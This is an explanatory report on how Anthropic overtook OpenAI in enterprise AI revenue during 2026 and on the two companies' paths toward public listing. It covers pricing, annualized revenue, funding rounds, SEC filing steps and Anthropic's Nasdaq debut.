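# OpenAI versus Anthropic in enterprise AI sales and the race to public listing in 2026

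## The two companies, what they sell to businesses, and how a company lists its shares

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, OpenAI mostly under the name ChatGPT and Anthropic under the name Claude. In 2026 both prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after the largest IPO on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and aims to list in 2027. Both now depend heavily on business customers, though Anthropic has done so for longer; OpenAI first became known for its consumer chatbot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that businesses bring in most of the company's revenue, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI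 expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

Enterprise revenue is money from businesses and other organisations rather than individual consumers, but the two firms publish no common definition of it. A freelance programmer who uses a personal subscription all day for clients' work could be counted as either a business customer or a consumer.

### Two firms with shared roots

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders included Brockman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who now runs it. Training models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the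 OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%. Microsoft, the largest outside backer, held about 27% at that point, before the 2026 funding rounds. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is another big shareholder.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and offers versions for consumers and for companies. Codex, its coding agent, is probably the product that matters most in its competition with Anthropic. A coding agent is a program in which a model works through a programming task on its own, reading and editing files and running tests until it finishes or gets stuck.

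Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Anthropic's models and chatbot are both called Claude, and its coding agent is called Claude Code.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the specific purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect directors who will together make up a majority of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*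 (2026) called Anthropic's legal form "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggested it might put off some investors. That contrast seems overstated, since OpenAI's operating company has had the same legal form since 2025. The difference is that a foundation with a large stake oversees OpenAI, while trustees with no financial stake oversee Anthropic.

Amazon held nearly 15% of Anthropic at the listing and Google about 14%, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a compilation of filings and company statements by a software vendor that builds on Anthropic's models. All four sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell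 Claude, and Google competes with it through its own Gemini models.

### How a business pays

In the simplest arrangement, a company pays a monthly fee per employee. If it buys 100 seats, 100 employees can use the chatbot, and often the coding agent, up to some limit.

Customers pay for the API, the interface through which their own software calls a model, by usage rather than by seat. The seller charges for each token, a unit of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that the model reads or writes. A bank that builds Claude into its complaints department through the API therefore pays more when it handles more complaints.

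A business can also buy the same models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centres probably already run much of its software. The customer usually still pays by the token, but the charge appears on its cloud bill, under terms its lawyers have already approved, and can often count towards money it has promised to spend with that cloud company. The cloud company keeps a share, so the AI firm has to report either everything the customer paid (gross revenue) or only its own part (net revenue).

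A company's bill can differ greatly depending on whether it pays a fixed fee or pays by usage. At a fixed $100 per employee per month, a hypothetical firm with 100 employees would pay $10,000 a month however much they used the model. For usage pricing, AllMind gives a September 2026 list price for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 of $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million it writes. An ordinary question might have the model read 1,000 tokens and write 500, which would cost 3.5 cents. If every employee asked 20 such questions on each of 20 working days, the firm would owe $1,400 for the month.

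Now the employees start handing work to a coding agent. The agent works in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line, or running a test. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it has to reread the record of the whole job at each step. Suppose a job begins with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of which the model wrote. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second, and 118,000 at the last. In total it reads 3.45 million tokens, although the record is only about as long as a novel. At list price the reading costs $34.50 and the writing $1.25, together about a thousand times the cost of the question.

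Nobody sensible pays quite that. Sellers offer caching, a much lower rate for text the model has just read, and AllMind puts Anthropic's at $0.25 per million tokens. Leaving aside any charge for storing the text, the job then costs about $3.26, which is still more than 90 questions' worth. If each employee gives the agent five such jobs a day, the month looks like this:

| What the 100 employees do | Fixed fee | Metered bill |
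|---|---|---|
| Ask questions only | $10,000 | $1,400 |
| Ask questions and run five agent jobs each per day | $10,000 | about $34,000 |

Sellers that charge a fixed fee per seat bear the cost of the extra computing, so they cap each seat's usage or charge for anything above the cap. When usage is metered, the customer pays for the extra computing, so coding agents can multiply an AI company's sales even if it signs no new customers. Those sales can shrink just as fast if customers find their bills alarming and use the agents less.

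List prices are a poor guide to what a business will pay. According to AllMind, recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones did, so processing that text costs about 30% more at the same price per token.

### Annualized revenue

AI companies' sales can multiply within months, which yearly accounts capture poorly. The companies and the people who write about them therefore mostly quote annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which is the sales of a recent short period projected over a full year. A company that sold $500 million in April has an annualized revenue of 12 × $500 million, or $6 billion. Its actual sales would reach that amount if it sold as much every month for a year as it did in April.

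For a growing company, annualized revenue is well above actual revenue. If a firm sells $100 million in January and its sales grow 10% a month, it sells about $285 million in December. Its annualized revenue at the end of the year is then $3.42 billion, 60% more than the $2.14 billion it actually sold that year.

Anthropic's figures have the same gap. Its run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month. Fortune (2026) called the run rate astonishing but warned that it was "no guarantee of the future". Six months at that pace would have brought in $23.5 billion. Actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was lower, at $16.3 billion according to Dina, mostly because revenue was much smaller in the early months.

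Customer counts use the same projection. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites a rise in customers with annualized spending above $1 million, from 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 by early April, as a sign of "genuine stickiness". But two months of growth is weak evidence that customers will stay, and if the count is based on a single month's bill, a customer qualifies by spending about $84,000 in that month.

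### From confidential draft to first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks for investors.

Companies now tend to begin the process in private. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), any company may submit a draft S-1 for nonpublic review, a privilege that Congress first gave only to smaller "emerging growth" companies. Competitors can't read the accounts during the review, and a company that changes its mind can drop the plan without having published them. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June 2026 and said it provided an option to go public. OpenAI disclosed its own a week later in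 a statement, quoted by AllMind, that added "it may be a while". A confidential draft is therefore weak evidence of when a company will list. Anthropic was trading within six months, whereas by August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

SEC staff then read the draft and send questions. The first questions take about 30 days, or longer for a complicated business, according to a guide on the legal publishing site Mondaq. Staff try to read the draft as an investor would, and they also check websites and press articles for anything that contradicts it. The company answers, amends the draft, and usually gets more questions. The staff don't judge whether the shares are worth buying, and every prospectus has a warning about this on its cover.

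The company must then publicly file the S-1, along with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before the roadshow, when the company and its banks present the offering to investors. The wait gives outsiders time to read the accounts first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025) explains that the SEC kept this rule when it widened confidential review in March 2025. Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026), a law firm's account of SEC discussions about smaller companies, includes a suggestion to shorten or abolish the wait. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, so its roadshow could begin no earlier than 10 November.

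That first public filing often leaves out important numbers. Anthropic (2026) stated on the day that it had not yet determined the number of shares or the price range. A company adds these later in an amended S-1, usually just before the roadshow, when the banks ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price. The company can raise the price range if demand is high, or lower it or withdraw the offering if demand is low.

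Finally, the SEC declares the registration "effective". The company may not sell any shares before then, as the SEC's *Going Public* guide explains. The company and its banks agree on one offer price, typically the evening before trading, and the banks allot shares to investors at that price. The next morning, the exchange matches buy and sell orders, which set the price of the first public trade. Investors in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share, and the first public trade was at $111.50. The company receives the offer price, less the banks' fee, so any gain on the first morning goes to the investors who were allotted shares.

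Founders, staff and early investors usually can't sell their shares as soon as a company lists. They sign lock-up agreements with the banks that bar them from selling for a period, commonly 180 days, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the share price. The terms are negotiable. In August Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual while letting existing holders sell in the offering itself, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. In the end, Dina reported, staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

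### Why list at all

Companies list their shares mostly to raise money. Cleary Gottlieb's *The IPO* (2023), a law firm's guide, gives raising capital as the most common reason, and a listed company can also sell more shares later. AI companies have an unusually large need for capital because of compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity over future years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus at length, put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, both counted before the IPO. The payments fall due over years and customers' money will cover part of them, so the funding gap is smaller than the $669 billion difference. But a company with commitments of that size has good reason to want access to as much investor money as it can find.

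Listing also makes it easier for staff to sell their shares. AI companies pay people partly in shares. While a company is private, the price of its shares comes from the last funding round, and employees can sell only when the company arranges a sale. Once it is listed, its shares have a daily market price, and employees can sell them after the lock-up ends. These sales are separate from raising capital, even when both happen in one offering. When an employee or an early backer sells shares in an IPO, the money goes to the seller rather than the company.

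In exchange, the company must publish audited accounts and, at present, report every quarter on Form 10-Q. The SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead, on a new Form 10-S, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026). This was still a proposal on 24 November, when four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms. A company's shares can fall after a quarterly report even when the news is good. AllMind gives the example of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose shares fell 11% in one day in February after it reported 70% growth.

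Founders can keep control of a company after it lists if investors accept the arrangement. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share, Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but not on the election of directors chosen by the Trust. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and their buyers cannot outvote the founders on those general matters. Whatever its share classes, a public company still has to explain poor quarterly results. OpenAI gave a broadly similar reason for not rushing to list, saying in June that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

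## How Anthropic gained business customers and passed OpenAI in revenue, 2023 to August 2026

OpenAI had a famous product, ChatGPT, before Anthropic had any sales. Anthropic earned its first revenue in about early 2023, judging by a statement from GIC, a Singaporean state fund that helped lead its February 2026 funding round. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts the company's 2023 revenue at $41 million. OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue of $5.7 billion, more than Anthropic's for all of 2025. Anthropic passed it the next quarter, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

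### Consumers and companies

ChatGPT's popularity gave OpenAI a lead that depended on consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. But many of them pay nothing, and most subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, that consumers supplied 50% to 60% of OpenAI's revenue. ChatGPT's growth had stalled by August, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026).

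Anthropic targeted companies, especially their programmers. Rolfes and Futurum Group both put businesses at about 80% of its revenue. These are outside estimates from before Anthropic published its accounts, and it is unclear whether they separate business from consumer revenue in the same way for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Still, the figures suggest that Anthropic led in business sales before it led overall. If Rolfes's revenue shares held in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic made about $3.8 billion from businesses and OpenAI made between $2.3 billion and $2.9 billion. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, supports this. According to AllMind, it found that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models in November 2025, up from 12% in 2023. If PitchBook's revenue shares are right, Anthropic made about $9.2 billion from businesses in the second quarter, roughly three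 times as much as OpenAI, while OpenAI still led among consumers by $1 billion or more.

### When the lead changed

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The growth was uneven, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives revenue for the second quarter of 2025. Revenue for the other quarters of that year can be calculated by subtraction from the totals for longer periods in Sacra and in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026).

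| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | about $0.37 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | about 110% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.39 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 47% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed through 2025 and then accelerated sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, while Wheatley put Anthropic's growth at "more than 50%", which badly understates it. To stay ahead, OpenAI would have had to double its revenue in those three months. ChatGPT's stall widened the gap, but developments at Anthropic must explain most of it.

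The gap of $4.9 billion is somewhat inflated, since Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross and OpenAI reports its sales through Microsoft net.

Revenue for the quarter also beat Anthropic's forecast. The company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion, according to Futurum Group. By mid-August it was telling them that revenue had passed $11.5 billion, more than 14 times the figure a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*). The prospectus later confirmed this and showed an operating profit of $974 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

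Annualized revenue dates the change more precisely, with Anthropic probably moving ahead of OpenAI in late March or the first days of April 2026. Anthropic's own announcements, collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, above $30 billion on 6 April and above $47 billion in May. Futurum Group gives $19 billion for March. *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a figure above $65 billion for the end of July. OpenAI's quarterly revenue, annualized, was $23 billion in the first quarter and $27 billion in the second.

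Its growth was also fastest around then. The run rate rose by about 55% a month between 12 February and 6 April, and by roughly 15% a month from May to the end of July. Even the slower rate would multiply sales fivefold in a year, but the slowdown that investors noticed in the autumn had begun before the end of summer.

### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. OpenAI released a first version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May, according to Sacra, so Anthropic's head start was only two or three months.

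According to Futurum Group, Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its full launch in mid-2025, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. That was double its level on 1 January, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. Converge Digest's *Anthropic Lands $30B to Scale Multi-Cloud AI Infrastructure* attributes to Claude Code about 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

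But Claude Code's $2.5 billion was only 18% of Anthropic's run rate at the time, which Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gave as $14 billion. Claude Code supplied about a quarter of the $5 billion that Anthropic had added since the end of December. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore came from outside its best-known product, though these shares understate the importance of coding, since companies that make other coding tools also pay for Claude through the API. Rolfes was still quoting the $2.5 billion in June, next to a company total of $47 billion, but the two figures are almost four months apart and can't be used to calculate Claude Code's share.

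Anthropic's quarterly growth fell for most of the year after Claude Code appeared, then surged in early 2026. This timing suggests that the product alone doesn't explain the surge. By then, Claude Code had probably become good enough for programmers to give it long jobs, which use far more tokens than questions do. If so, improvements in the underlying models mattered at least as much as the launch.

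### Model quality

Rolfes cited SWE-bench Pro, a test of how well models fix problems in real software, as evidence that Anthropic led in coding. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Rolfes expected such a lead to last six to twelve months, but argued that customers would stay longer because they had built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it would be inconvenient.

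Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and partly blamed a period of weaker practical quality for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. If that's right, users disliked the model that led the benchmark by more than ten points, so the benchmark is weak evidence of why companies were buying.

Sacra found that companies often use both firms' models and move work between them when a new release does a particular job better. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Those customers moved from one Claude model to another, which is easier than changing supplier, but the figure suggests that they choose again every few months. A company that has just retested its tools on a new Claude model could also test them on GPT.

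Quality nonetheless fits the timing better than most other explanations. Revenue surged when programmers thought Claude was clearly ahead and grew more slowly when they were less sure. But the pattern covers only a few quarters at one company, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer anyway.

### Sale through three clouds

In February 2026, according to Converge Digest, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier model provider available on all three big American clouds (Amazon, Google and Microsoft). Customers of any of the three could therefore add Claude to their existing cloud bill.

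Sales through cloud providers made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica, or about $7.8 billion. If the share was the same in the second quarter, Anthropic's direct sales that quarter were about $6 billion, less than OpenAI's total of $6.7 billion. Many of the cloud customers would presumably have signed up directly if they had needed to, though no one knows how many, so it doesn't follow that the clouds put Anthropic ahead.

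Amazon and Google had sold Claude for years before the surge, so their role was probably to help Anthropic turn demand into revenue quickly once it arrived. But Anthropic pays the three cloud companies twice, once for computing and again through a platform fee, as Fried (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

Anthropic also reached large organisations through consulting firms. According to Sacra, Deloitte made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC uses it internally and includes it in work for clients. The Deloitte figure covers everyone with access, so it doesn't show how many employees used Claude.

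### Dear tokens and cheap tasks

Anthropic's flagship models cost more per use than many rivals' models. Rolfes argued to Axios, in remarks 赵 relayed in August, that they could still be cheaper per finished task because a more accurate model needs fewer repeat runs and less human checking.

Suppose a good model costs $4 per attempt at a programming job and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cheaper one costs $2 and succeeds half the time. A company that retries until the job is done will need an average of 1.25 attempts with the good model, costing $5, and two with the cheaper one, costing $4. If each attempt also takes $10 of a programmer's time to check, the totals rise to $17.50 and $24, making the good model the better buy. In this example, Rolfes's argument holds only if the company counts its staff's time.

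That may be why it suits programming, where the people who check the work earn a lot. There is little direct evidence. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management told Axios that Anthropic had been far better at "token efficiency", or using fewer tokens to do a job, but that OpenAI had closed part of the gap. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The comparison is with Anthropic's own Opus 5, and both models came out after the second quarter ended, so the figure can't explain why companies chose Claude over GPT in the spring.

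Many customers thought they were paying too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock", and quoted an early Anthropic investor who thought the risk worth watching. It also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Axios published its report, because new spending by other customers far exceeded any cutbacks.

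### Customers who kept spending more

Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from companies that were already paying it. Investors measure this with net revenue retention, which is the amount that a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then. Customers who left count as spending nothing, so 100% means the group's total spending hasn't changed.

In June, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's figure at 140%, and 170% at most. The prospectus later put it at about 900%. The estimate was far too low partly because Rolfes had so little data to work from, and told Morningstar that the numbers on customers' regular payments were "all over the place".

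Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, according to Sacra's figures. If last year's customers were spending nine times as much, they brought in about 70% of that revenue and new customers brought in the rest. This estimate is rough because it depends on which customers and months Anthropic counts.

Lorica attributes the 900% retention ratio to customers' small initial spending. A bank that spent $20,000 on a trial and then $180,000 on a modest rollout has a ratio of 900%, and so does a company whose spending rose from $2 million to $18 million. The ratio will fall as initial spending grows, even if every customer is happy.

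GIC said in February that the number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in twelve months. It said businesses typically began with one use, such as the API or Claude Code, and then added others. By the time of the prospectus, nearly 2,000 customers were paying at least $1 million a year and 250 at least $10 million, according to Fried.

Usage pricing made this easy and brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. It also leaves Anthropic exposed to a few big buyers. Lorica notes that many large customers can cut their spending at once, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue over those nine months.

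### How much of the lead was coding?

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, and its lead over OpenAI was equal to 42% of that. If coding brought in more than 42% of Anthropic's revenue, then Anthropic's revenue without coding would have been smaller than OpenAI's total. Claude Code alone probably didn't reach that level. At its February share of 18%, it would have brought in about $2.1 billion. Coding's total share also depends on how much API usage was for programming, which the breakdown Sacra takes from the prospectus doesn't show because it separates revenue into usage charges and subscriptions.

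Other evidence suggests that coding was well above its 18% minimum. According to Rijo, users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average. A programmer running agents continuously can spend that much in an afternoon. It therefore seems more likely than not that Anthropic owed its lead to programmers, though nobody outside the company can prove it.

People disagree about whether other office workers will follow. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026, and said in the prospectus that its adoption had "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". That's encouraging for Anthropic, but adoption doesn't necessarily bring in revenue, and far more companies already had a Claude account when Cowork launched than when Claude Code did.

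Lorica gives a reason to expect less from other kinds of work. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies tend to want more of it, which increases demand for coding agents, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't want more claims. Rolfes, though generally very positive about Anthropic, saw its dependence on coding as a risk because revenue would narrow if companies' use of AI for programming levelled off or split among specialised tools before Anthropic had time to find other sources. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code was already close to saturation by the autumn.

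### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told investors in August that its growth had picked up since it released a new generation of models in July, but it gave them no numbers, according to Wheatley. Axios soon reported that Brockman had told staff the company's run rate was $40 billion, a figure 赵 repeated.

That is about 50% above the $27 billion a year implied by its second-quarter revenue. Some of the difference is the usual gap between a run rate and actual revenue, but a company still growing at 18% a quarter would have been far below $40 billion by mid-August, so OpenAI's claim was probably true. OpenAI was still far behind Anthropic's $65 billion. It also expected businesses to provide more than half of its revenue by the end of the year, which meant competing for the customers who had put Anthropic ahead.

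## Funding rounds and listing plans, March to September 2026

According to press reports in early 2026, both companies were expected to list by the end of the year, but only Anthropic did. OpenAI's expected date moved to 2027 over the summer. Anthropic listed less than three weeks after the end of October, the month first reported for its listing.

Most of these dates came from unnamed people. In the table, "stated" marks what a company or its chief executive said openly.

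| When | OpenAI's expected listing | Anthropic's expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2027 | No decision (stated) |
| January to March 2026 | October to December 2026 | October 2026 or later |
| Early June | No date set (stated) | No date set (stated); October or later |
| August | 2027 or sooner | September or later |
| September | Not 2026 (stated) | Late October or early November |

For OpenAI, listing in 2027 was a return to an earlier plan. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Friar was considering filing in late 2026 and listing in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). By January the plan had apparently sped up. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had hired finance executives and begun informal talks with banks about listing in the fourth quarter, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* said that Altman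 wanted to list in the fourth quarter, while Friar still wanted 2027. That account is second-hand, but it fits the Reuters report on Friar.

### The March and May funding rounds

OpenAI closed its largest funding round on 31 March. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Those three account for 90% of the round. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power, so some of the money will go back to them.

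Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individual investors through banks for the first time, and had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

Anthropic followed on 28 May with a $65 billion Series H round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. This was two and a half times its February valuation and made it the more valuable of the two companies by valuation. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026).

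Investors valued OpenAI at about 35 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic at about 20 times. OpenAI was bringing in $2 billion a month when its round closed, while Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion. The comparison is rough because the companies count cloud sales differently and OpenAI's valuation was set two months earlier. Still, OpenAI's investors were counting on a lot of growth that it had yet to deliver, and its revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter.

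### Two confidential drafts in a week

Anthropic announced its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June. On 8 June, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had "recently submitted" its own draft and was disclosing this because it expected a leak. The Associated Press reported the news the next day in *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), published by Fortune. Both companies used the SEC's Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell shares. Neither gave a price, a number of shares or a date.

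On the day of Anthropic's notice, WNYC carried an NPR story in which analysts at the investment firm Wedbush Securities described "a race to reach public markets". But a confidential draft doesn't commit a company to listing, let alone to listing first.

SEC staff can review the confidential draft while the company decides on a listing. Anthropic took 21 weeks to go from its confidential draft to a public prospectus, then 24 days from the prospectus to its first trade. A company that has finished the review and keeps its accounts up to date can skip most of the first wait. In June, Altman told staff that he expected a listing "within the next year" and that filing "gives us optionality if we want to go sooner", according to The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports*.

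The AI infrastructure company Nscale filed publicly for an IPO in September and then postponed it, partly because it still had SEC comments to address, according to an unnamed person quoted in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

Confidentiality covers only a company's own filing. While Anthropic's draft was private, SpaceX disclosed in its public S-1 that it was supplying Anthropic with 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* reported this along with the choice of banks, which Bloomberg had learned of the day after Anthropic's announcement. JPMorgan Chase was also working on the IPO.

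According to Banking Exchange, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic was considering Morgan Stanley for "lead left", the bank named first on the prospectus, which usually runs the sale. Under this arrangement, Goldman Sachs would be the stabilisation agent, which can buy shares to support the price if it drops after trading begins. The two banks also led OpenAI's filing, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026).

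### SpaceX goes first

It was unclear whether the stock market could absorb offerings this large. Saudi Aramco had held the record for the largest initial public offering, $29.4 billion, since 2019. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at $3.6 trillion. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought his AI company xAI in February.

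Companies sell only a small part of themselves in an IPO, so investors didn't have to find the full $3.6 trillion. SpaceX sold shares worth about 4% of its $1.77 trillion valuation. If OpenAI and Anthropic had sold the same fraction at their latest valuations, the three offerings would have raised about $150 billion. That is around four times the $36 billion that 71 other IPOs had raised in 2026 by the time SpaceX listed, a total reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Raises Record $75 Billion in Historic IPO, Reaches $1.8 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

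SpaceX raised $75 billion on 11 June by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) reported. According to 24/7 Wall St., CNBC put orders at about five times the shares on offer, which implies about $375 billion. Real demand was probably lower, since investors who expect to get only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want. Even so, large investors wanted so many shares that SpaceX cut the portion for individuals from a planned 30% or so to just over 20%.

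SpaceX also gave its banks an over-allotment option, which stabilisation agents normally use. The banks could sell investors up to 83.3 million more shares than the company was issuing, or 15% more. If the price rises, the banks buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they buy them in the market, which helps to hold the price up. Using the whole option would have brought the total SpaceX raised to $86.2 billion.

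SpaceX shares rose 19% to $160.95 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) described relief across a stock market that had risen all year on hopes for AI.

SpaceX's share price had fallen by late June, and the decline appears to have made OpenAI more cautious, according to Herald Business, citing The New York Times. SpaceX's share sale had shown that investors would put up $75 billion at once, but not that a valuation approaching $2 trillion would hold. Anthropic seems to have been encouraged by the amount raised. By late August it was preparing a sale that could be bigger than SpaceX's, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from Bloomberg. The doubt about whether such a valuation would hold mattered more to OpenAI, because it was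 holding out for a particular valuation.

### OpenAI puts off its listing

The first report of a delay came on 25 June, 17 days after OpenAI's announcement. According to PitchBook, OpenAI's advisers had given management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for the full amount. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. PitchBook added that OpenAI had "committed to no date" and that "everything else is reporting". The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had held no pre-IPO meetings with investors.

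The $1 trillion target was only 17% above the March valuation, but it was 40 times OpenAI's annualized revenue, which PitchBook put at $25 billion in July. That multiple was twice what Anthropic's investors had paid in May. IPO investors would also have been able to examine OpenAI's accounts. Waiting to list made sense if OpenAI expected its revenue to grow enough to justify the valuation.

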